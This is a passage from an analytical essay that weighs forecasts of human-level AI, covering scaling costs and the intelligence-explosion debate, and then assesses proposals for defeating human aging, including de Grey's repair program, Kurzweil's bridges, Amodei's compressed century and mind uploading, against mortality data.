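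His remaining complaint is that models still make things up. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), he recalls that Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. Musk now expects superhuman AI in everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each forecast and got no answer. At the end of 2024, he did make a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, turning published proofs into a form that software can check, and writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. AI looks much closer to managing the game and proof tasks now than it did then. Literary merit is harder to judge, because no program can score it.

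Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, is a milder skeptic. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, could not yet do the job of an employee or an intern. They were poor at using a computer and did not retain what people taught them from one day to the next. He had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that trains a small chatbot, and had found agents of little use because his code was unlike the code in their training data.

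He took a rule about reliability from his years at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first "nine", and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. The rule explains why impressive demonstrations can come many years before a product. It also fits the large gap between the 50% time horizon and any horizon an employer could rely on.

Part of Karpathy's assessment was out of date within weeks. In January 2026 he reported that, roughly between November and December, he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to leaving about 80% to agents. He was describing his own programming and gave no new date for AGI. Still, he had misjudged how soon agents would become useful in his own field, which he was well placed to assess. His point about learning on the job has held up better. A harness can store notes for a model to reread, but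 an employee gains more from a year at a company than a good set of notes.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known argument that progress would slow in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), a reply to Kurzweil. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs it roughly as follows.

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
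2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain will take too long. Each level that scientists explain reveals a more complicated one, so they need ever more specialized knowledge to go further. This is the complexity brake.
4. Copying a brain doesn't avoid the problem, because a scan is useless without knowledge of how the parts behave.
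5. AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch, faced the same brake and showed no sign of exponential progress.
6. Human-level AI will therefore not arrive by 2045.

Allen and Greaves also criticized Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. They wrote that such laws describe past rates of progress and "will work until they don't".

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints parts of both articles. He compared his law to thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule but the behavior of the whole gas is highly predictable. He thought the same held for single inventions and technology as a whole. But he assumed what he needed to prove, because no one has derived steady exponential growth from the behavior of inventors the way physicists can derive the behavior of a gas from the random motion of its molecules.

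Kurzweil's reply about the brain was better. Allen had stressed that evolution refined each neural circuit separately, which would make the brain almost endlessly complicated. Kurzweil pointed out that the genome contains the brain's design in only tens of millions of bytes, yet an adult brain has about 100 trillion connections. Most of the structure must therefore come from repeated patterns and from learning. This limits the size of the design, but even a small design can take a very long time to discover.

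Large language models provide the test that neither side had in 2011. Their makers wrote a fairly short training program and let the network learn from text, without first working out how people understand language. Nanochat's 8,000 lines produce a chatbot this way, and the chatbot is far more complicated than the code, as in Kurzweil's argument about the genome. Cannon (2011) had already objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can build working systems they do not understand. Evolution, an even older example, produced brains without understanding anything.

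Allen's premise therefore no longer holds in general. *Existential risk from AI* quotes him and Greaves as writing that without deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". People have created software that proves theorems and helps with AI research, though brain science is still far from such an understanding. A defender can say that no system is yet human-level by the stricter definitions, and that the remaining progress will require the missing science. That is possible, but it needs a separate argument, because the premise originally rested on the claim that nobody could produce the abilities without first explaining them.

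Science may still get harder as it advances, even if engineers do not need that particular science, and AI research may get harder too. The evidence that AI research is getting harder would be that developers must put in more and more resources to get the same improvement.

### S-curves and rising costs

Many things that grow exponentially at first follow an S-curve, or logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling. If *y* is the present level, *K* the ceiling and *r* the initial rate, the growth rate at any moment is

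*r* × (1 − *y*/*K*).

Suppose METR's time horizon has a ceiling of 2,000 hours, a working year. At 16 hours, the horizon would be at 0.8% of the ceiling and growth would be 0.8% slower than without one, which would lengthen a four-month doubling time by about one day. At 200 hours, growth would be 10% slower, which is still less than the difference between published estimates of the doubling time. Growth would not slow by half until the horizon reached 1,000 hours.

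A steady trend is therefore no evidence against a ceiling a few doublings away. Theodore Modis, a physicist who applies S-curves to business and history, tried to find where growth slows by looking at a much longer period. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted a curve to the gaps between milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet. He concluded that the pace of change was near its peak and that major milestones would soon come further apart. Kurzweil used the same milestones as evidence of acceleration without a foreseeable end. Their opposite forecasts came mostly from the choice of curve, and the choice of milestones was itself a matter of judgment.

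Kurzweil told Allen that each technology has an S-curve, but that researchers look harder for a successor as its limits come into view. When engineers in the 1950s could not keep shrinking vacuum tubes, computing moved on to transistors. Reinforcement learning is a more recent example. Kurzweil's argument requires the successor to arrive in time, though, and past successors do not guarantee another.

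The philosopher Toby Ord bases his doubts on how much computation progress requires, which is easier to measure than any upper limit on progress. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) starts from a finding, often cited by proponents, that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computation to train it. The error is roughly proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computation. Halving the error therefore requires 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

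A millionfold increase in training computation would take about nine years at the growth rate Epoch estimated. If the cost of the largest training runs kept rising as it has, it would be about 2,600 times higher by then. Better methods could shorten the wait to between five and six years. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord found reinforcement learning even less efficient, estimating that 10,000 times more of it produced roughly the same gain as letting a model think 100 times longer on each problem.

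Proponents reply that halving the prediction error is the wrong goal, because small reductions have brought large gains in what models can do. Those gains are real, as Ord's title acknowledges, but the reductions still require just as many resources. His argument implies that progress will slow unless methods improve faster. The steady pace of 2026 is evidence against the view that the money or the easy gains had already run out, but much weaker evidence against Ord's longer-term argument.

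### Walsh's doubts about an intelligence explosion

Proponents think progress could outpace these costs mainly because AI could improve itself. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six arguments against such runaway self-improvement. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, still expected superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years (between 2046 and 2056), but thought that we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves".

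He first argues that whether intelligence "explodes" depends on how one measures it, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Of the two main measures of AI progress, Epoch's index has risen in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizon, which is based on task length, has grown exponentially. Nobody has shown that a task twice as long requires twice the intelligence.

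*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) replies to all six arguments, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) collects further replies. Four of the exchanges are brief.

| Walsh's argument | Reply |
|---|---|
| Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. | Yampolskiy says nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training. *AGI Safety Literature Review* adds that better mental representations could improve the quality of thought as well as its speed. |
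| Human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, so nothing special need happen when machines pass it. | Yampolskiy says people can in principle compute anything that any computer can, which makes their level special. |
| Physical laws, and perhaps laws of complex systems, limit any intelligence. | The limits may lie too far above us to matter. |
| Some problems have no solution, and others take more steps than any computer could perform. | A machine can far surpass people without solving them. |

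Walsh has the better argument about the human level. An ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable given enough memory and time, so this property cannot explain why an intelligence explosion would begin at the human level. The two arguments about limits are correct but do little to settle the dispute, since a machine could be vastly more capable than any person and still be subject to those limits.

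His other two arguments matter more. One is that doing a task well differs from improving one's ability to do it. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, but only people had improved the methods of machine learning. Yampolskiy called this probably the strongest objection. It is much weaker now, because language models can write and run machine-learning experiments, and a model that does AI research well improves AI. METR found, with little confidence, that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is evidence that models have begun to do this.

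Walsh's remaining argument concerns diminishing returns. If the first improvement adds half of the system's original intelligence, the next a quarter, then an eighth and so on, the system can improve forever without ever doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy answered that diminishing returns need not lead to a ceiling. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows beyond every limit, but so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. His example shows that a ceiling is not inevitable, but it does not support an intelligence explosion.

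An intelligence explosion depends on what the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an AI's capacity to design better AI rises in proportion to its intelligence. In a simple model, ability *I* improves at a rate proportional to *I*^*k*. If *k* is 1, growth is exponential. If *k* is greater than 1, *I* reaches infinity in a finite time, as in a mathematical singularity. If *k* is less than 1, growth continues but falls further and further behind an exponential. Walsh gave reasons to expect a low *k*, and Yampolskiy gave reasons to think it could be high, but neither had data to estimate it. The data so far cover only a few months of AI-assisted research.

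### Capable machines, slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a case that does not depend on progress in AI slowing down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to other technologies they consider "normal", such as electricity and the Internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it.

They separate three stages that people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as a better language model. Application turns a method into a product, such as software that drafts contracts. Adoption happens when people and organizations use the product and change their habits, training and rules to suit it. Benchmarks measure invention, but the economic effects come mainly from adoption, which happens only as fast as institutions change.

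Narayanan and Kapoor use electric motors as a historical example. Factory owners who replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganized the work. Adoption should be slower still in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of the cases when outside researchers tested it. Such failures give hospitals a good reason to wait for evidence, and laboratory tests can provide only part of it.

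They therefore expected AI to transform the economy over decades, so it is too early to judge their forecast. Programmers have adopted agents much faster than factories adopted motors, as Karpathy's experience illustrates, but adoption should be easiest in programming. Programmers can test results at once, undo mistakes easily and start without anyone's permission.

Proponents answer that, unlike every earlier technology, AI can do the work needed to adopt it. A motor could not redesign a factory, but a company could give Amodei's powerful AI a job without rebuilding anything, and could also ask it to plan the reorganization. This reply is good where the delay comes from a shortage of skilled work. It is weaker where a company must wait for a license, a court ruling, or a trial to measure an outcome that takes years to appear.

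Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and once directed MIT's AI laboratory, has tested similar doubts in public. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. He gave each event a date by which it would happen, a date before which it would not, or the label "not in my lifetime". He is generally cautious because he thinks a working demonstration is a small part of the job, and that putting a technology into wide use takes far longer than its inventors imagine.

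In his list of predictions, Brooks expected the next big idea in AI after deep learning to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he later counted large language models as that idea. He expected a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He was too cautious about driverless taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no service would let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited part of one American city, before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, eight years before Brooks's earliest date, with remote staff to help cars that get stuck. Yet Google had begun the project in 2009, and most American cities still had no such service in 2024, so Brooks was broadly right that a demonstration is a long way from general use.

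### What can be true while scores keep rising

Narayanan and Kapoor make no prediction about benchmarks, so rapid benchmark gains are consistent with their position. A model could pass every existing test while hospitals and courts worked much as before. For the same reason, their position is a weak argument against the arrival of human-level machines. It mostly concerns what happens after they arrive, so it casts more doubt on the hope of a quick cure for aging than on the forecast about AI.

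The claim that something is missing can also be true if the tests do not measure the missing ability, as with physical understanding, learning on the job and very high reliability. The broader claim that language models can only repeat what they have read is inconsistent with the results in mathematics. Skeptics who argue that something is missing now have to say which ability it is and how anyone would notice if it appeared, as LeCun does with robots and Marcus does with his ten tasks.

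On the evidence up to autumn 2026, the curves had not flattened. They may still flatten before machines reach human level, since an S-curve could produce the present figures before it bends. But a skeptic needs a separate reason, such as the costs Ord describes, to expect the bend after two more doublings rather than twenty.

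## The case that aging can be defeated within decades

The hope that people now alive will escape death from aging needs evidence of its own, separate from predictions about AI. Proponents start from the link between disease and age. Under the Gompertz law, an adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years. Deaths from most single diseases also rise exponentially over a wide range of ages, according to *On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics*. Curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age would cut everyone's risk by a quarter, but each person would be back at their old risk about three years and four months later. The cure would add only about that much to the average life, because the people it saved would soon die of something else. A much longer life requires treating whatever makes all these diseases more common with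 age.

### Repairing the damage

The best-known plan for such a treatment is to repair the aging body at intervals, as a mechanic maintains an old car. *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (De Grey, 2006) compared this plan with two more popular ideas.

Some researchers targeted a single chemical process, hoping that it drove all the others. Antioxidants are the usual example. After half a century of work, the most encouraging results came from mice with extra antioxidant proteins, and even these lived no longer than some ordinary laboratory strains. Most researchers preferred to trigger a response that the body already has. Yeast, worms, flies and rodents live longer on less food, and a drug might produce the same effect without the hunger. Supporters often predicted that people would live about 20% longer. De Grey expected far less, because eating less seemed to add between six months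 and a year in every species, which is a large part of a mouse's life but very little of a person's.

His argument for repair depends on the body tolerating damage up to a threshold. Metabolism, the chemistry that keeps a body alive, causes damage from the start of life, yet people who look after themselves notice little decline until about halfway through their lives, so the body must be able to tolerate some damage. A treatment that regularly brought the damage back below the threshold would postpone frailty, even if it didn't remove all the damage or slow the production of more.

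Repairing the damage should also be easier than preventing it. Prevention would require researchers to alter metabolism, which the body depends on and nobody fully understands, whereas repair only requires them to recognize the damage and remove it. Repair is also more useful to people who are already old, because slowing the damage does little for someone who already has most of it.

De Grey lists seven kinds of damage and proposes a repair for each. He calls the program Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). "Negligible senescence" means aging too slow to detect.

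| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells die or shrink, and the body does not replace them | Stem cells, growth factors and exercise |
| Worn-out or toxic cells remain in the body | Treatments that kill them |
| Changes to the DNA in the cell nucleus cause cancer | Removing every cell's ability to lengthen its telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes |
| Mutations build up in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy | Working copies, in the nucleus, of the genes for 13 mitochondrial proteins |
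| Waste collects inside cells | Enzymes from microbes that can digest it |
| Waste collects between cells | Prompting immune cells to swallow it |
| Unwanted chemical links form between proteins outside cells and stiffen tissues | Molecules that break the links |

The proposals differ greatly in difficulty, and the cancer proposal is the most drastic. Telomeres get shorter as cells divide, so a tumor that could not lengthen them would eventually stop growing. But the stem cells that renew the blood, skin and gut also need to lengthen their telomeres. Doctors would have to keep restocking those tissues with new stem cells for the rest of the patient's life, and a patient who missed the treatments would die.

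The plan also depends on a complete list of harmful changes. De Grey includes an age-related change only if metabolism causes it and it eventually harms the body. He therefore leaves out nuclear mutations unrelated to cancer, which he thinks build up too slowly to matter until people are several times as old as anyone now gets. If he is wrong, the seven repairs would still help, but less than he expects. In his 2004 article, de Grey accepted that new problems would appear at ages nobody has yet reached, and he trusted researchers to find remedies in time. No one can check this until people reach those ages.

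The demographer Jay Olshansky once remarked that everyone who has tried to defeat aging is dead. De Grey replied that every difficult technology fails until it first succeeds. He is right that past failure doesn't prove a goal impossible, but we also can't tell from it whether a cure for aging is like the airplane in 1900 or like a perpetual-motion machine, which can't be built.

De Grey therefore proposed a test that could persuade the public before any human treatment existed. Researchers would take healthy mice from a long-lived strain, wait until they reached two-thirds of their normal lifespan, and then triple the time they had left. Mice that normally live three years would start treatment at two and live to five. He thought researchers would probably manage this within ten years if they had about $100 million a year. No laboratory has yet done it. For people, he put the chance of a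 first set of SENS therapies within about 25 years at 50%, if the early research soon got proper funding.

### How fast medicine would have to improve

De Grey expected the first therapies to halve the damage at best, and to give a middle-aged person about 30 more healthy years. Yet he also wrote that the people who got them would probably live for more than 1,000 years on average. Both figures can be right only if later therapies arrive soon enough, and the Gompertz law lets us calculate how soon.

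Let *m* be a person's risk of dying this year. A year of aging multiplies the risk by 2^(1/8), or about 1.09. If medicine meanwhile lowers the death rate at every age by a fraction *d*, next year's risk is

*m* × 1.09 × (1 − *d*).

If a person's risk of death rises by 9% with each year of age, death rates must fall by about 8.3% a year to keep that risk constant, because 1.09 × (1 − 0.083) is about 1. De Grey's figure of about 10% is higher because he assumed that risk rises a little faster with age. He complained that the economists who wrote about longer lives had not considered what would happen if death rates fell by more than 2% a year.

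If a 65-year-old's risk of dying within the year is 1%, the risk after *n* years is 1% × 2^(*n*/8) × (1 − *d*)^*n*. The table shows this risk after 20 years and the age by which half of such people would have died.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Risk at 85 | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 87 |
| 2% | 3.8% | 91 |
| 5% | 2.0% | 100 |
| 8.3% | 1.0% | 134 |
| 10% | 0.7% | Never |

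Progress at 2% a year gives these people three to four extra years. Raising the rate from 5% to 8.3% gives them another 34 years. The "never" in the last row is mathematically correct, because the yearly risks would shrink so fast that nearly 60% of the group would never die. But death rates would have to keep falling by 10% a year forever, including those from accidents and wars, which no repair of the body can prevent.

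Close to the escape rate, a small difference in age makes a huge difference in lifespan. De Grey calculated that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. People who got the first therapies just in time would live perhaps 20 or 30 years longer than their parents. They would be frail and at high risk of death for many of those years, so most would die before the therapies improved enough. Slightly younger people would never become that frail.

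Therapies would be more likely to come in steps than to improve steadily each year. A treatment that makes a body eight years younger halves its risk of death, and one that makes it 20 years younger divides the risk by 5.7. To escape aging, people need an average of one year of rejuvenation for every calendar year. De Grey argued in 2004 that even a 30% increase in healthy lifespan would give the first patients another 20 years, "an eternity in science", during which researchers could develop therapies worth a further 30%, and so on.

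His later paper explains how imperfect repair could do this. Someone with about 25 years left to live receives therapies that halve each kind of damage, which makes the body 15 to 20 years younger. Afterward the person ages at about half the usual speed and returns to the starting condition about 30 years after the first treatment. The next therapies have to be better, because much of the remaining damage is the kind that resisted the first ones. De Grey thought they would be, because a technology improves fairly reliably after its first success, though that first success is hard to predict. His examples were powered flight, computers and the control of infectious disease.

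Flight only partly supports the argument, because aircraft improved very quickly for about sixty years but airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. The argument allows for some delay between therapies, but not a long one. De Grey estimates that the first therapies would add about 40 years to the 25 that a patient had left. If better ones took 65 years to arrive, the average patient would die just before getting them.

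The calculation also assumes that death rates fall equally at every age, which they have not done so far. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2019), in *COMPENSATION EFFECT OF MORTALITY*, analyzed United Nations figures for 241 countries and regions. Where younger adults have a lower risk of death, the risk rises more steeply with age, so the rates in all these populations converge at about 94.5 years. The same researchers had found almost the same age in data from before the 1960s, when mortality was much higher. Past progress has therefore greatly reduced the risk of death at 65 but has reduced it little at 95. The 65-year-old in the example would face a yearly risk of about 13% at 95. If that rate doesn't change, progress at younger ages will allow more people to reach 95 but not to live much longer than that.

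De Grey answers that vaccines, surgery and better food never repaired the damage of aging, so we can't infer the limits of repair from their effects. That is reasonable, but it means the long decline in death rates isn't evidence for his plan either. The plan needs support from experiments in which someone repairs an old body.

### Kurzweil's bridges

Ray Kurzweil thinks medicine is already about a third of the way to escape velocity. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that people use up a year of remaining life for each year they live, but get about four months back from scientific progress. He expects them to get back the full 12 months sometime between 2029 and 2035.

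The same arithmetic converts these figures into falling death rates. A fall of 2% a year returns almost three months, while four months requires about 2.8% and 12 months requires 8.3%. For Kurzweil's forecast to hold, the benefit must triple in 5 to 11 years, growing by 10% to 25% a year. He expects medicine to follow the exponential curve he finds in computing. But cheaper computing does not guarantee similar growth in months of life. Computing power increased enormously during decades when life expectancy rose by only months per year.

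He and the physician Terry Grossman divide the route into "bridges". Each only has to keep people alive until the next is ready.

1. People use present knowledge of diet, supplements and medicine to slow their own aging.
2. Biotechnology, increasingly guided by AI, produces much better drugs during the 2020s. They do not cure aging, but they extend many lives long enough to reach the next stage.
3. In the 2030s, robots too small to see patrol the body and repair it from inside.
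4. In the mid-2040s, people make backup copies of their minds.

In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*, Kurzweil (2024) relies on simulation to speed up the second bridge. By the end of the 2020s, he expects simulators to produce some of the most important evidence on a drug's safety and effectiveness in hours rather than the years clinical trials take. He accepts that a simulation might miss a danger and make an unsafe drug look safe, but it could also include far more patients than any real trial, with every combination of age and illness. He thinks such simulations will help the most diligent and best-informed people reach escape velocity by around 2030.

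Kurzweil's favorite example shows how far simulation is from replacing human trials. He told Science Friday that Moderna used AI and simulated trials to find its COVID vaccine in two days. Moderna did settle on a design that quickly, but it then had to test the vaccine on people, including about 30,000 volunteers in the final trial, and approval of the first such vaccines took nine months by Amodei's count. Simulation would have to replace most of those months, and it can only reproduce side effects whose biology the programmers already understand. McCarty points out in *Levers for Biological Progress* that biologists can't yet predict whether a bacterium given a single plant gene will make a working protein from it.

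Kurzweil's case depends mostly on the third bridge, nanorobots. He argues that our immune system evolved when few people lived long enough to get cancer or Alzheimer's disease, so there was little selection for defenses against them. Nanorobots would destroy every kind of germ. They would also monitor the blood and adjust its hormones, nutrients, oxygen and toxins, assisting or replacing the organs that normally do this. He expects people to have largely overcome both disease and aging by the end of the 2030s.

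No one has built a robot that can do any of this inside a person. Even in theory, controlling the contents of the blood would solve only part of the problem. Kurzweil says that the major organs, except the heart and the brain, work by adding substances to the blood or removing them. Heart disease and dementia are among the main causes of death in old age. Nanorobots would also have to repair tissue, which means dealing with every item on de Grey's list.

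Kurzweil's plan works only if each bridge is ready in time. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) objects that he treats progress as a straight line, although the history of technology is full of detours and dead ends. If the drugs come when he expects but the robots are 20 years late, many of the people who relied on the drugs will die before the robots are ready.

### Amodei's compressed century

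Dario Amodei expects AI to do what biologists already do, only much faster, so his case does not depend on nanorobots. His argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* has five steps.

1. A few discoveries drive most of the progress in biology, and a shortage of talented researchers limits how often they happen.
2. Powerful AI, in his demanding sense, would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.
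3. Biology and medicine would therefore advance in 5 to 10 years as far as they otherwise would in 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".
4. That much progress would double the human lifespan to about 150.
5. The extra years might give most people now alive enough time to reach escape velocity.

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year, and that together these account for more than half of all progress. Most are tools with many uses, such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes, or new kinds of microscope. He gives three reasons for thinking that talent limits the rate of these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial defense system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize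 that they could use it to edit genes. Finally, many successful projects were small and cheap.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes entirely from successes. Once someone has made a discovery, it is easy to see how others could have made it sooner. Equally clever ideas that failed in the laboratory are rarely remembered, so nobody knows how many ideas an AI would have to try for each one that worked. A scientist who has made one great discovery also finds it easier to get money and good students for the next.

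For the second step, Amodei asks readers to imagine a virtual biologist and not a program that analyzes other people's data. It would choose experiments, direct robots or human assistants to carry them out, and invent new methods of measurement. Millions of copies could work at once, which helps because he thinks many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. He stops at a tenfold gain because intelligence is not the only thing research needs. He lists five limits:

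- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and some experiments cannot begin until earlier ones have finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose among them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a vastly better computer could forecast the motion of three bodies under gravity only slightly further ahead.
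- People impose constraints through laws, habits and fears. Amodei thinks these have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- The laws of physics are absolute, so nothing will ever travel faster than light.

In biology, Amodei expects the first three limits to matter most, with human constraints coming in when clinical trials begin. He also thinks intelligence can get around many of these limits over time, for instance by finding a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires a live animal. This explains why he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. More copies of an AI can run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the last. However many AIs work on a treatment, if it needs three rounds of trials, one after another, and each takes four years, the trials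 will take 12 years.

The length of such a round is therefore crucial. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a huge study to detect such a small effect. He thinks a drug with a large effect could go from start to finish in about a year, so a few attempts would fit easily into a decade.

Whether this applies to aging depends on the kind of treatment. Suppose 20,000 people aged 65 join a trial, each with a 1% yearly risk of death, and half of them get a therapy that makes them eight years younger. Within a year, about 100 people die in the untreated group and 50 in the treated one, a difference far too large to be chance. If the treatment instead makes them age at half speed, their risk after a year is only about 4% lower than the untreated group's, and it takes 16 years to become half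 as high. A trial could therefore quickly show that repair of the kind de Grey proposed works, even without a biomarker of aging, while a drug that only slows aging would need a biomarker or a very long trial. That is why a biomarker matters so much to Amodei, who expects to slow aging.

The fourth step is the weakest. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades. A century at that pace would lower them by 87%, which would eliminate most cancer, but the 95% reduction he hopes for would take about 150 years. Even on the generous assumption that death rates from every cause fall by 2% a year at every age, they would halve slightly less than three times in a century. Under the Gompertz law, each halving of death rates adds about eight years of life, so the average lifespan would rise by about 23 years, to roughly 100. Adding 75 years would take more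 than nine halvings, or around 320 years at the present rate.

Even if AI compressed a century of medical progress into a decade, it would not double the human lifespan with more of the same advances. It would have to slow the rise in the risk of death with age. Amodei still expects the trend in lifespan to continue, because he thinks any smooth trend in something complex is the sum of many different advances. Kurzweil makes a similar argument for exponential growth in computing, but medicine has no proven successor to the methods that produced its past gains.

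Amodei also mentions drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. The turtles show that 120 years is not a universal limit, but humans have evolved separately from turtles for hundreds of millions of years, so it may not be possible to alter a human body to last as long.

His last step can succeed even if the lifespan of 150 does not come first. If death rates now fall by 2% a year and AI made progress ten times as fast, they would fall by about 18% a year, more than twice the escape rate. A speedup of slightly more than fourfold would be enough. Ten years at the tenfold pace would cancel 23 years of aging, and since people would age ten years in that time, they would come out 13 years ahead. But after that, medicine would need to keep improving at more than four times its old rate for as long as they wanted to stay alive. This again assumes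 that progress helps the very old as much as everyone else.

Amodei calls his forecasts guesses that "could very easily be wrong" and admits that he used no rigorous method to produce his list of expected cures. But he has not retreated from these forecasts. At Davos in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said that doubling the human lifespan was "not at all crazy" and that AI might do it within five to ten years. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further out. If the short estimate is right, his forecast would have lifespans doubling between 2032 and 2038.

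### Copying a mind

Some proponents hope to live without a body altogether by copying their minds into computers. Researchers would have to map the brain's cells and their connections, determine how each connection acts and how strongly, and run a simulation accurate enough to think and remember as the person did.

Maps of the brain's wiring are improving. The first complete map of a nervous system, a worm's, was published in 1986 and had about 7,000 connections. In October 2024 an international team published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain, with about 500 million connections. The largest map has therefore doubled in size roughly every two and a half years since 1986. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections, 200,000 times as many as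 the mouse map. If that rate continued, a map of a whole human brain would be possible in the late 2060s, but this is a very rough projection from only the worm and mouse maps. Scientists also still can't reproduce all of the worm's behavior from its wiring diagram, after 40 years of having it. And these methods require cutting the brain into thin slices, so nobody could be mapped this way and go on living in their body.

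Kurzweil imagines a gentler method, in which people connect their brains to computers that extend their thinking, and the digital part grows until it does most of the thinking. He expects that by the mid-2040s it will be powerful enough to model the biological part and save a copy. Today's brain implants pick up signals from only a tiny fraction of a person's neurons, so this plan depends on a connection that nobody knows how to build.

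Many philosophers object that a copy would not be the person. Suppose a scanner could copy a woman's mind without harming her. She would walk out of the clinic as before, and when she died years later, her own experience would end even though the copy existed. The copy would be exactly the same if the scanner had killed her, so it is hard to see why she would have survived then. Defenders answer that people already survive the gradual replacement of most of the matter in their bodies, and that if a mind moved into a machine a little at a time, as in Kurzweil's version, there would be no moment at which one person ended and another began. This reply is stronger for gradual replacement than for a backup that someone would switch on only after the original had died. Kurzweil leaves open whether restoring a backup would restore the person, and calls this a philosophical question that people will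 have to face within the lifetimes of most of those now alive.

Amodei does not expect mind copying within his window of 5 to 10 years, because the obstacles are social as well as technical. Anyone who hopes to be copied would have to rely on medicine to stay alive until it is possible.

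## The case that aging will not be defeated in our lifetimes

Most scientists who doubt that people now alive will escape aging do not call it impossible. They argue that past gains in life expectancy came mainly from preventing early deaths, and that rich countries have few early deaths left to prevent. Further large gains would have to come from treating aging itself, which no doctor can yet do. Death records are good evidence about the past, but much weaker evidence about treatments that nobody has tried.

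### Slower gains where people live longest

In 1990 Jay Olshansky, now at the University of Illinois Chicago, predicted that gains in life expectancy would slow even if medicine advanced faster. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), he and three colleagues tested this prediction against death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), as well as in Hong Kong and the United States.

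They define radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy at birth of 0.3 years per year. This is a lower threshold than the phrase suggests, since the United States averaged about 0.33 years over the twentieth century, according to the medical website Peter Attia MD. But if life expectancy kept rising by 0.3 years annually for another 75 years, it would go from 88 to about 110 for Japanese women.

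Hardly any population kept up that pace. Hong Kong did in the 1990s and South Korea did in the 2010s, but eight of the ten populations gained less than 0.2 years per year in the 2010s. American life expectancy fell for part of the period. *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, a summary from Olshansky's university, UIC, puts the average gain in the longest-lived populations since 1990 at six and a half years, or about 0.22 years per year.

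At 2019 death rates, an average of 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys in the ten populations would live to 100, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* Hong Kong had the highest shares, at 12.8% and 4.4%. The American shares were 3.1% and 1.3%.

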